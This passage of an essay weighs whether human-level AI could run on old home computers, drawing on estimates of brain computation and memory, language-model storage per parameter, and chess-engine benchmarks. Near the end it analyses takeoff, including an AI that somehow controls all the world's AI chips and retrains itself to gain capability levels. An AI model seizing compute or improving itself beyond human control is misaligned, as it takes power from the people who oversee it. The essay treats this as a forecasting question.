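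Sandberg and Bostrom also projected when a million dollars would buy enough hardware to emulate a brain. For an emulation at the level of spiking neurons, Grace quotes 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers and 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. The 2019 projection was too optimistic, because at about $10,000 for a V100, a million dollars bought around 10^16 FLOP/s in 2020, a hundredth of what Sandberg and Bostrom thought necessary.

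An emulation has to do much more than human-level AI does. It has to reproduce one person's memories and habits, and its designers can't leave out a detail until they know it doesn't matter. The table is therefore best read as an estimate of the computation needed to copy a brain without understanding how it works. Someone who knew what a group of neurons was computing could write a program to compute the same thing without simulating the chemistry.

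The strongest recent evidence for high estimates concerns single neurons. David Beniaguev and colleagues built a detailed simulation of one cell from the cortex and trained neural networks to predict its output, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers, but a small network with a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the currents from one type of receptor, NMDA. By Carlsmith's calculation, the large network takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so the reference desktop could not run it in real time for even one neuron. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

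Carlsmith discussed an unpublished manuscript of this work, which appeared in *Neuron* in 2021, and did not think it settled much. The researchers expected that a smaller network might do the job, and they were predicting exact spike times and voltages that the brain may not need. Forecasters also need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but nobody could use the hurricane as one, so a system that is hard to predict isn't necessarily good at computing.

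There is also an argument that imitating the complexity inside a neuron should take fairly little computation. A neuron receives most of its signals on dendrites, which branch like a tree, and each branch can transform the signals it collects before passing them on. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A simple model adds them up (1,000 FLOP) and applies one transformation (10 FLOP), totaling 1,010. A model with ten branches, each of which adds 100 inputs and transforms the result, takes 1,100 FLOP, plus 20 to combine the branches. The branched model can do more interesting things with only 11% more computation. But if a program has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, while signals arrive only about once a second at each synapse, the branches could multiply the computation by 100 or more.

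The State of Brain Emulation 2025 report includes a fairly realistic scenario that simulates each neuron as five separate compartments. Running it in real time would take 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 98% of it for the synapses. With about 170 trillion synapses in a brain, that is about 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse, although a spike may reach each one only once a second or less. A program that skipped idle synapses could avoid most of this computation. The neurons alone would still need about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, three times the top of Carlsmith's range. The scenario also leaves out long-term learning, which an emulated person would need to form new memories.

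Neuroscience since 2020 has made the high estimates more detailed without showing that a program needs that much detail. The best test, which nobody can do yet, would be to simulate a whole nervous system, simplify the simulation step by step and see when it stops behaving like the animal. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, and they completed one for an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. But they still have no simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Researchers have enough computing power to simulate the worm, but they lack measurements of how its neurons respond and change.

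### From the brain to the reference desktop

The next table gives the ratio of each brain estimate to the reference desktop's 10^10 FLOP/s, which shows how far the desktop falls short. It also gives the ratio for the 1996 home PC, which does about 2 × 10^8 FLOP/s.

| Estimate for the brain (FLOP/s) | Times the reference desktop | Times the 1996 PC | Desktop's time for one hour of brain activity |
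|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 6 weeks |
| 10^14 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 14 months |
| 10^15 | 100,000 | 5 million | 11 years |
| 10^17 | 10 million | 500 million | 1,100 years |

These ratios overstate the desktop's usable speed because they are based on its peak speed. The Pentium 4 that ran a language model in 2026 reached only about a tenth of its peak. The ratios also leave out limits on how much memory the machine has and how quickly it can read that memory.

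The Metaculus forecast that Byrnes criticised, 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, gives a still larger gap. It is 300 times the figure that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, but the two are compatible because the forecasters were predicting what early human-parity AI will use, and engineers in a hurry may build something much less efficient than a brain. The forecast is also nearly four years old, and AI has changed a lot since then.

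None of these figures is a minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a town that wants to build a brick bridge and has only one old bridge to learn from. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, the builders know that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design would need only 10,000. Similarly, a good estimate of the brain's computation would show that a computer of that speed is fast enough for some human-level AI program, but a more efficient program might run on a much slower computer.

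For some tasks the difference is enormous. A person who multiplies two large numbers in their head uses a great many spikes, while a computer does it with one operation. Moravec rated people at less than a millionth of a MIPS for general calculation, or under one instruction a second, although he thought their brains were worth 100 million MIPS. Vision is a fairer example than arithmetic, which evolution had no reason to make brains good at. Animals have depended on vision for hundreds of millions of years, and the brain's methods for it may be hard to beat. Christiano expected the brain to use most of its resources, nearly as efficiently as possible, on at least some tasks. If he is right, a program that could do everything a person can would need nearly as much computation as the brain does.

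The early-2000s claim therefore depends on how inefficient the brain is. A program on the reference desktop would have to do the brain's work with a hundred-thousandth of the computation if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, or a thousandth if it performs 10^13. Byrnes thinks the brain does much less useful computation than its synapse count suggests, while the AI researcher Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is close to the limits of efficiency.

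## How much a mind must store and how fast it must be read

Too little storage is a harder limit than a slow processor, because users can wait for a slow computer. If the knowledge a program needs does not fit on the machine, the program cannot run there at any speed. If it fits only on the disk, the processor may spend nearly all its time waiting for data. Memory could therefore rule out an old desktop even if the right program needed very little arithmetic.

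Counting the connections in a brain suggests that a mind needs tens of terabytes of storage (tens of thousands of gigabytes), but tests of what people learn and remember suggest that it needs a few gigabytes or less.

### From synapses to memories

Most neuroscientists think that the brain stores memories in the strengths of its synapses. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) count 10^14 synapses and allow 5 bits for the strength of each. The total of 5 × 10^14 bits, or roughly 50 TB, would fill more than 600 disks like the reference desktop's. They call this total a vast overestimate because it assumes that any combination of strengths would make a working brain.

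Synapses may be the wrong thing to count. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) lists evidence against the standard view that synapses store memories. For example, fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, even though the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook proposes that the machinery that reads genes also stores memories, but this is speculative.

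In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated human memory by measuring what people remember, without considering the brain's hardware. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory counted. To remove the effect of guessing, he compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He then converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

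The result was about 2 bits a second for every kind of material. At that rate, 16 hours a day for 70 years would add up to about 370 MB, and Merkle gives a lifetime total of "a few hundred megabytes". The reference desktop could hold that in its 0.5 GB of memory, but with little room for anything else.

Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle, and people may know a good deal that tests like his do not detect. He titled his 1988 reply to a critic *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. Someone designing a mind would need to know those capacities too.

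Language seems to take up very little of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated what an English speaker has to learn about sounds, words and grammar. Nearly all of that information is the meanings of some 40,000 words and idioms, at about 300 bits each. But those bits are only enough to distinguish one meaning from another, such as an accordion from a piano. They don't include how either instrument is built or who plays it.

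Zheng and Meister estimate an upper limit on how much a person can store from how fast people take in information. A good typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. Champions at memorising digits and playing cards manage 5 to 18 bits a second. A person who stored 10 bits every second for a hundred years would accumulate less than 4 GB, and the human genome would add at most 0.8 GB.

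This ceiling may be too low. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits a second includes only differences that change the outcome of a task, so hitting the same key a little harder adds nothing. People might still learn from such details. Zheng and Meister also list 30 to 50 bits a second for recognising objects, and at 50 bits a second the century's total would be 20 GB.

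They reply to the objection about unconscious learning with the case of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The stripes changed the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex, but the kittens had learned only that lines fall within a 40-degree range out of a possible 180, which is about 2 bits of information. The calculation is fair for one simple regularity, but it is little help in estimating how much someone stores in learning to recognise thousands of faces.

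### Byrnes's 10 GB and the savant

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB. He guessed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, would compress to 100 GB with little loss, and that it held 100 times as much information about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on as any person does. A person would therefore hold about 1 GB of such information. He thought that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores this kind of knowledge, which gives at most about 10 GB for the whole cortex. As a check, he calculated that a person storing 100 bits a second for 25 years would reach the same total, and he thought that rate was, if anything, too high.

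The estimate depends heavily on the factor of 100, for which Byrnes had no measurement. If GPT-3 held only ten times as much as a person, the same steps would give 100 GB. One commenter objected that Byrnes had assumed the answer by supposing that a 2022 language model already contained everything human language ability requires.

If Byrnes is right, each synapse stores on average about a thousandth of a bit. He explains that the figure is so low because synapses also do the brain's computing, so knowledge used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex, for example, has hundreds of thousands of small patches, and each probably has to learn separately how to detect an edge. A program can keep one copy of the edge detector and apply it everywhere. A computer engineer replied in the comments that chips with many parallel processors need many copies too. The reference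 desktop has only one processor, so it would need only one copy, but it would have to process the patches one at a time.

In June 2024, Byrnes added a correction after a reader, Gunnar Zarncke, reminded him of Kim Peek, an American savant said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes thought this much text might compress to about 3 GB, or substantially more if it included things like telephone directories. He now found 10 GB "pretty shaky" and felt more comfortable with a limit of 100 GB.

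Peek's case is weaker evidence for the higher figure than the correction suggests. At a million characters per book and one bit per character, 9,000 books come to about 1.1 GB. Reading for eight hours a day over forty years, Peek would have had to store about 20 bits a second, which is faster than most memory champions memorise but slower than people read. The story could therefore be true and his memory still fit within the 10 GB limit. Human-level AI also doesn't need a memory like Peek's, since engineers and lawyers do their jobs without memorising a single book.

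Byrnes's second correction matters more for old computers. He had confused the information a system stores with the capacity it needs while it learns. A model with 10^11 parameters that has trained on a single token has enormous capacity but stores almost no information. He now thinks the spare capacity is useful because a learner has to track a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all wrong, in case evidence builds up for one of them. Once learning is over, the system no longer needs most of this capacity. That would explain why AI developers get better results by training a large model and then shrinking it than by training a small one from the start.

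A desktop that only runs a finished mind could therefore use much less storage than the mind needed in training. But people keep learning as they work, and Byrnes thinks real AGI must too. He guesses that the extra capacity matters for less than 1% of the signals in the brain, and that a compact copy could handle the rest. The full-sized version would still have to be stored somewhere, and the reference desktop has only 80 GB.

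### How much a language model stores per parameter

Researchers can measure how many bits a neural network stores, which nobody can do for a brain. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. The researchers measured memorised information as the number of bits the trained model saved in describing the data. As they added more data, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

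Later results are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested small sets of parameters added to an already trained model and found up to 2 bits per parameter, possibly an underestimate because the training was short. An earlier experiment with invented facts, by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, also found about 2 bits.

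At these rates, a network that held 10 GB of information would need between 22 billion parameters (at 3.6 bits each) and 100 billion (at 0.8). Rounded to 4 bits each, the parameters would take up 11 to 50 GB. The lower figure is optimistic, since rounding probably destroys some of the 3.6 bits of information in each parameter. Either network would fit on the reference desktop's disk but would be far too large for its memory. The 700 million parameters that fit in memory would hold about 175 MB if each stored 2 bits of information, which is roughly what Landauer thought a person remembers.

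Better programs may not reduce the storage that facts require. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that a better method can let a model store a skill more compactly, but that the model must still store each arbitrary fact, such as the year a university was founded. Storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, even if the right era can be inferred. Li tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones showed no measurable gain in factual knowledge over older ones of the same size.

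A program doesn't have to keep every fact in its parameters, though. At 1 MB per book, the desktop's disk could hold 80,000 books as plain text, and the program could look things up as a person does. Its parameters would need to hold only enough knowledge to choose the right book and understand the page.

### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell criticised a draft of Byrnes's post, arguing that a very compact memory takes more computation to use. In the comments, he gave the example of programs that store a three-dimensional scene. A neural network can store the scene in very little space, but the computer has to use every parameter to work out the colour of a single point. A large table of points takes up far more space, but the computer can go straight to the entry it needs. Cannell thinks the brain resembles the table, in that it uses many synapses so that each thought activates only a few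 of them. In his view, compressing the brain's contents into 10 GB would mean more computation for each thought.

He also calculated that running the large version of the brain directly, with 10^14 synapses, would require fetching about 10^14 bytes a second, which would take a hundred of the RTX 4090 graphics cards that Byrnes had in mind. The same rate would take 20,000 reference desktops.

Byrnes replied that if the brain saves computation by spreading its knowledge out, it should get more thinking out of each operation than a compact language model does. He estimated that GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process a token and learn from it. A tenth of the cortex, running for the third of a second that a thought might take, uses about 3 × 10^12 FLOP. On these figures, GPT-3 is instead ten times more efficient.

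Cannell answered that the true figure for GPT-3 was nearer 8 × 10^11 and that the brain's could be as low as 3 × 10^11, so the two were about equal. He thought the brain's size helps mainly with learning, because its language areas need perhaps a hundredth as much data as GPT-3 did. Byrnes thought the argument was coherent but mostly wrong.

GPT-3 can't settle the matter for either side because it was much less capable than a person, so one of its tokens and a human thought may not be comparable amounts of work. Programmers often use more memory to gain speed, but an old desktop is short of both. If a mind's knowledge takes up 10 GB in its most compact form, the disk can hold a version at most eight times larger. In Cannell's account, the brain's storage is thousands of times larger than the knowledge it holds.

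### Could a mind work from a disk?

The next table compares the estimates with the reference desktop. The times assume the disk's fastest reading speed, 49.3 MB/s.

| What the machine must hold | Size | Where it fits | Time to read all of it from disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a language (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.5 MB | Memory | 0.03 seconds |
| What a person remembers (Landauer) | 0.1 to 0.4 GB | Memory, just about | 3 to 8 seconds |
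| A century of learning at 10 bits a second (Zheng and Meister) | 4 GB | Disk | 80 seconds |
| Byrnes's limit of 2023 | 10 GB | Disk | 3.4 minutes |
| Byrnes's limit of 2024 | 100 GB | Two disks | 34 minutes |
| The strength of every synapse | 50 TB | More than 600 disks | 12 days |

Byrnes's graphics card could read 10 GB from its memory a hundred times a second. An ordinary language model of that size has to read all 10 GB for every token, so on the reference desktop it would write about 18 tokens an hour. A twenty-word sentence would take an hour and a half.

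A mind that consulted only a small part of its knowledge at a time would need to read much less data per second. Byrnes argues that people work this way. Someone may look at a painting and not think of an old drawing it resembles until a friend mentions the drawing. If the brain went through all its memories several times a second, the person would not need the reminder. In language models that use only a few of their parameters for each token, Li found that the total number of parameters is a better predictor of what a model knows than the number used per token. So knowledge can go unused most of the time and still be available when needed.

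Suppose designers divide 10 GB of knowledge into 100,000 blocks of 100 KB. The disk takes 13.9 milliseconds to reach a random block and 2 more to read it, so it can fetch about 60 blocks a second, or about 20 in the third of a second that Byrnes allows for a thought.

The program also has to select which blocks to fetch. It could keep a summary of each one in memory as a list of 256 small numbers, which would take 26 MB in total. Comparing the current thought with every summary would take about 5 × 10^7 FLOP, or between 5 and 50 milliseconds depending on how close the Pentium 4 gets to its peak speed.

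The desktop has about 0.35 GB of memory to spare. If half of that held the skills the program always needs, the other half could hold about 1,700 blocks, and replacing all of them would take about half a minute. The program could discuss one subject fluently and then pause when somebody switched to another. The computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's post proposed a similar design, in which the system loads whichever of its specialised networks suit the task.

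So the disk is fast enough for a mind organised in this way, but it is unknown whether a human-level mind can be. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would run very slowly from the disk because the parameters it uses change with every token. The designers of a mind that runs from disk would have to find a way to keep the same blocks useful for many tokens in a row. People also make connections between distant subjects, and a program that searches short summaries would miss any connection that the summaries leave out.

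The skills in constant use might not fit in memory either. Byrnes believes existing programs for recognising speech, analysing images or controlling a robot would each compress to less than 1 GB. A robot would need several of them at once, and even one could fill the desktop's memory. A system that worked only through text would be more likely to fit.

### The 286

The 286's 16 MB of memory is an eighth of the lowest estimate of what a person remembers. It could hold ten times what Mollica and Piantadosi think an adult knows about English, but not a normal adult's knowledge of the world. A neural network that filled the 16 MB with 4-bit parameters would have 32 million of them. The network would take more than ten minutes to produce a token at the 10^5 FLOP/s of a 286 with a maths chip, or a minute or two if it used only whole numbers.

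A disk would help a 286 less than it helps a 2003 desktop. Disks sold with 286 computers typically held 20 to 40 MB. Even if an owner somehow connected 10 GB of storage, reading it all once at half a megabyte a second would take more than five hours. Byrnes also doubts that a 286 could work out missing knowledge as needed, because its processor is too slow.

None of this strictly refutes Yudkowsky, who spoke of general intelligence and not of an educated adult's memory. A superintelligence might be able to write a program that reasons very well, knows almost nothing and learns what it needs for each task. But such a program would have to fit both its reasoning and what it had learned into 16 MB, and would have to erase one subject to make room for the next. The home PC of 1996 had more room, since its disk, usually 1 or 2 GB, could hold Landauer's few hundred megabytes, though not Byrnes's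 10 GB.

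## Whether a program could need far less computation than the brain

If Carlsmith's range for the brain is right, a human-level program would need at least a thousand times less computation than the brain to run at human speed on the reference desktop. Nobody has written such a program. People who think it is possible argue that the brain is wasteful, and cite measurements of how little computation is enough for a few narrow tasks, mainly chess.

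### Where the brain might waste computation

Evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction, and science is too recent to have shaped them much. Some researchers therefore expect AI to become far more efficient than the brain at writing code or inventing technology. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes expresses limited sympathy for this view. He thinks a scientist's mind could do without smell and some other functions, but dropping them would only cut the computation needed by about half. When people propose a better design for a mind, he usually finds that the brain already works that way or that the brain's way is better.

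Slow neurons may be a bigger source of waste. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) expanded on a remark he had made about them in 2008. If a neuron fires at most 100 times a second, a person who recognises a face in half a second takes about 50 successive steps. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of operations at once. A processor can do billions of steps one after another. It can also imitate a parallel method by doing the operations in turn, but a parallel machine cannot always speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the previous one.

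A programmer with a fast processor can use the brain's methods and others that the brain is too slow for. For example, a program that must find the sine of an angle in two steps needs a huge table of answers, but one allowed 200 steps can use a short formula and almost no memory. Byrnes suspects that the whole cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is a workaround for slow signals. Yudkowsky considered it obvious that long chains of steps would reduce the total number of operations intelligence requires. He also thought the brain's software was less than 1% as efficient as it could be, even before counting this advantage, but he did not calculate either reduction.

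In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell replies that a modern chip has up to 100 billion transistors and wastes nearly all of them if it carries out one instruction at a time. The most capable AI systems run on highly parallel chips and, like the brain, use few successive steps. This is a good reply for graphics cards, but it is weaker for the reference desktop, because that machine's processor completes only about four floating-point operations per clock cycle and so is close to the serial machine Yudkowsky had in mind.

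Another argument, from Byrnes, is that simulating neurons is a wasteful way to do what the brain does. He compares it to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, as it multiplies them. The laptop could get the same answer with vastly less work by multiplying the numbers directly, which takes a few clock cycles.

In December 2025 he added a real example, the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 MHz. Reproducing it perfectly on a PC required a 3 GHz processor, but less faithful programs ran the same games on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s, with a few patches for particular games. Giving up perfect accuracy therefore cut the required clock speed by a factor of about 120, though the PC still needed about eight times the console's clock speed. This is good evidence that a detailed brain simulation would be wasteful, but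 not that a program could do the brain's work with less computation than the brain uses.

### Byrnes's upper bound

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 signals between neurons per second and lowers it in two ways. He reduces the top of the range to 10^14 because he thinks the brain has about 10^14 synapses, and that the higher figure of 10^15 comes partly from treating all neurons as if they had as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He also thinks the average synapse receives closer to 0.1 than 1 signal per second.

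Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, and Byrnes is comfortable with 1. Byrnes cites a model in which the branches of a neuron mostly combine their inputs with simple logical rules such as "and" and "or", which would take much less than one FLOP per signal. He suspects real neurons also do other things. Multiplying 10^14 signals per second by 1 FLOP gives 10^14 FLOP/s, which he calls a very conservative upper bound.

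Nvidia's RTX 4090, the best gaming graphics card of January 2023, does almost the same, at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. This is the main basis for his 75% credence that one gaming PC of that date could run human-level AI at human speed. He gives 85% to a weaker claim, that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both figures assume that people have known how to build such an AI for about three years.

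The reference desktop would have to be 10,000 times faster to reach 10^14 FLOP/s. However, Byrnes also thinks that a program based on an understanding of the brain could need perhaps 100 times less computation than a simulation of its neurons. He leaves this saving out of the 10^14 figure as a safety margin. Applying it to his range of 10^13 to 10^14 gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, only 10 to 100 times the desktop's peak. Byrnes does not claim this lower range himself, and he says he offers the factor of 100 without justification. He declined to argue about home computers of the 1990s because he thought the answer would not affect any decision.

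His own doubts are mostly that his estimate is too low. If it is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses to save computation and will make up for it with bigger machines. In that case, people would still be running a large program years after the first human-level AI, even though a small one could be possible.

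Cannell accepts about 10^14 signals a second but disputes the conversion to a graphics card. In the comments on Byrnes's post, he points out that these cards reach their top speed only on dense tables of numbers, whereas each neuron in the brain connects to a small fraction of its neighbours. Most of the card's operations would be multiplications by zero, and Cannell estimates that it would need 10^17 FLOP/s. His *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives a lower figure, perhaps 10^16. An ordinary processor like the desktop's can skip the zeros, but it then has to fetch scattered items from memory, which is much slower than reading them in order.

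### Chess on old home computers

In 2018 Christiano said that a program could beat people at chess with a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". He thought a mind only as clever as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably do those jobs much better than people.

Byrnes found no calculation behind the insect comparison and made his own. An AlphaZero-style neural network that plays superhuman chess probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. The difference in speed is less clear than this difference in size. AlphaZero's network applies most of its parameters at each of the 64 squares, so it needs a few billion FLOP to evaluate one position. On Carlsmith's assumptions about synapses, a bee's brain would do the equivalent of 10^8 to 10^11 FLOP/s.

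Conventional chess programs can manage with less computation, and there are measurements of how much less. Chess organisations rate players on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. Human ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Kasparov was rated about 2850 when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997.

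In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how old a computer could be and still play chess at Kasparov's level with a modern program. He used Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that searches through possible moves without a neural network. On a modern computer, he ran 10,000 games between Stockfish and slowed-down versions of itself or older programs, limiting how many positions it could examine. He then converted these limits into MIPS and looked up which processors were that fast. Stockfish's rating fell to 2850, about Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS, which an Intel 486 from 1994 could just reach at 100 MHz.

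Moravec estimated that Deep Blue's special chips were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, so Stockfish reached the same level with roughly 40,000 times less computation. It also used less than a millionth of the 100 million MIPS that Moravec estimated for a whole human brain. The saving was smaller relative to the best PC programs of earlier years. Hippke estimates that better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000 compared with those programs.

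A year later he repeated the test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), with a method that others could reproduce. He started from Stockfish's published rating of 3302 at 17.5 million positions per move, then repeatedly halved the number of positions and measured how many rating points Stockfish lost each time. This time he used reports of how fast Stockfish ran on old processors, including a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, on which it examined 6,200 positions a second. The last column below uses that speed.

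| Positions examined per move | Rating | Time per move on the 1995 Pentium |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 47 minutes |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 3 minutes |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 22 seconds |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 11 seconds |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 3 seconds |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 0.7 seconds |

Hippke now concluded that Stockfish would have matched Kasparov on a home computer of 1997, three years later than in his first test, and that the PC programs of the time did not match him until about 2006. But 1997 seems too late. A good PC of that year examined about 76,000 positions a second, so the date is right only if the computer gets about one second per move. The match between Kasparov and Deep Blue allowed an average of three minutes per move, and with that much time even the 1995 Pentium would play at a rating of around 3200.

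These ratings are approximate. Programs earn theirs mostly against other programs, so a rating of 3200 may not mean quite the same for a computer as for a person. Hippke warns that the speeds he assigns to each year could be wrong by a factor of a few. Stockfish also had 1 GB of memory in the first test, which he says in a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang* was almost unheard of on a 486. But in a third post, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), he reports that the amount of memory changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points.

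With a chess program from 2016, a typical home computer of 2003 could beat any human player in history. The 3302 rating comes from an AMD processor about two years newer, which took 22.5 seconds per move. Halving the computer's speed would lower the rating by only 14 points.

Hippke's third post also separates the effects of better programs and better computers on chess strength. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much computation as the 2021 version to play equally well, while a good home processor became about 8 times faster over those years. He credits better programs with 50% to 70% of the improvement in strength, though he tested only fast games.

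There are signs of a limit to how far better software can reduce the computation chess needs. At high speeds, halving the computation hardly changes a program's rating, but near the bottom of the table a single halving lowers it by 200 to 300 points. Hippke suspects that future programs will not do much better on a 486, because such a slow machine limits what any program can do. Neural networks did worse than Stockfish on old machines. Leela Chess Zero, which uses one, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000.

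### From chess to open-ended work

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that a small, fast program beats people at Go for reasons that do not apply to running a company or doing research. Games like chess and Go are, in his view, too simple to use most of a player's brain. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a program can work out exactly what any move does to the board. He says a small network can learn everything there is to predict about such a game, so a larger one gains nothing, whereas in the real world there is always more to predict and larger networks keep improving.

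One commenter objected that if this were right, programs' advantage should shrink as games become more complicated, yet AI had already reached superhuman level at Dota 2, a team video game far more complicated than Go. Cannell's distinction is therefore not sharp, but Dota 2 still has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the AI's developers could run as many practice games as they liked.

Computing needs also differ enormously between tasks that once seemed similar. A commenter on *Measuring hardware overhang* noted that arithmetic used to be a skilled job, and that superhuman chess takes far more computation than superhuman arithmetic. Before the programs existed, people would have struggled to guess either requirement from how difficult they found the task. Scientific reasoning could also need far less computation than its difficulty for people suggests, or it could need nearly all of the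 brain's computing capacity.

Chess also requires little of what people know. Stockfish can play without any facts about chemistry, customers or the law, and it can use search in place of understanding because checking a move takes almost no time. An engineer who wants to know whether a new alloy will crack can't quickly test a million versions. The chess results are therefore better evidence about the computation needed for planning and calculation than about the computation needed for whole jobs.

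Hippke expected problems other than chess to have their own limits, such as memory or the time a task allows. He thought an Atari could not run a self-driving car, no matter how good the program. He hoped to repeat his tests on speech and image recognition, which are harder to score than chess.

### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell believes the brain is close to the Pareto frontier, where improving a design in one respect, such as speed, makes it worse in another, such as size or energy use. He argues first from energy. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell calculates that the brain uses about 10^-13 joules per signal, based on about 10^14 signals a second on 10 watts. A millionth of that would be 10^-19 joules, only about thirty times the minimum heat released by erasing one bit.

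Cannell thinks this is far too little for what a synapse does. He says each signal involves reading a stored strength, multiplying by it and updating it. The brain multiplies using electric charges that move partly at random, so it needs many of them for the errors to average out. Cannell estimates that a multiplication accurate to 8 bits takes about 100,000 charges. Sending signals along the brain's wiring also uses energy, perhaps a watt in total, he estimates in the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023).

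Cannell also argues that AI researchers are unlikely to discover a radically better method than the brain's. He says that evolution tested brain designs for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar solutions in several unrelated groups of animals. AI researchers then found much the same solution, large neural networks that learn from experience. He compares this with video games, where programmers learned to use each new machine to the full within a few years. He says no engineer will ever get Unreal Engine 5, a modern system for realistic 3D games, to run on an Atari 2600.

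The chess results weaken this comparison. Stockfish made home computers from 1997 play as well as those of 2006, so programmers in 1997 had not been getting everything out of their machines. But Stockfish's developers could test each change by playing thousands of fast games on modern computers, which programmers in the 1990s could not do. People may have needed better hardware to find the unused potential of the old hardware.

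If the brain is efficient, a sudden takeoff becomes much harder. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell wrote that there would be "little to no room for recursive self improvement", in which an AI rewrites its own program, becomes more capable and repeats the process. Such an AI would soon run out of improvements to its program and need more hardware, which takes months or years to build.

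His second post considers an AI that has to retrain itself for each improvement. He estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP and that each further level takes ten times as much as the last. He counted fewer than a million top-end AI chips in the world in 2023, which together could do about 10^26 FLOP a day. In a week, an AI that somehow controlled all of them might gain two or three levels if human level takes 10^24 FLOP, but less than one if it takes 10^26.

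The chip count is out of date, because AI companies have bought millions more since then. Cannell also accepted that some evidence would make a sudden takeoff more plausible, such as signs that matching the brain needs only the lower amount of training, or a breakthrough in training one AI across many separate sites. Even without a sudden takeoff, he expected AI to transform the world, with many human-like minds running at high speed.

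### Why energy may be the wrong measure

Several critics accepted much of Cannell's physics but denied that it had these consequences. Byrnes pointed out that a computer using a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the computer could do a skilled person's work, its electricity would be a minor expense. Another critic, in the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, asked why an AI could not get around any limit on efficiency by using more material and energy. A data centre has no size limit comparable to the one the skull places on a brain.

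This reply is about large machines, so it doesn't help someone who wants to use an old desktop. A more relevant objection came from a commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, who argued that Cannell had confused the computation needed to model a synapse with the computation the synapse contributes to thinking. The brain could use almost the least possible energy per signal and still send thousands of times more signals than a good program would need. Energy isn't what limits the reference desktop either, since its processor uses about 60 watts, several times what Cannell allows for the brain.

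Commenters also argued that because Einstein's brain used no more power than anyone else's, something other than hardware must have made him so much more productive, and a program might go further in the same direction. Cannell replied that credit in science goes to whoever makes a discovery first, so fame exaggerates differences in ability. He sees no sign that any of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived was ten times as able as von Neumann, and takes this as evidence that the brain's design has an upper limit. Even if he is wrong, one scientist producing a hundred times as much as another does not show that the second scientist's work could be done with a hundredth of the brain's computation.

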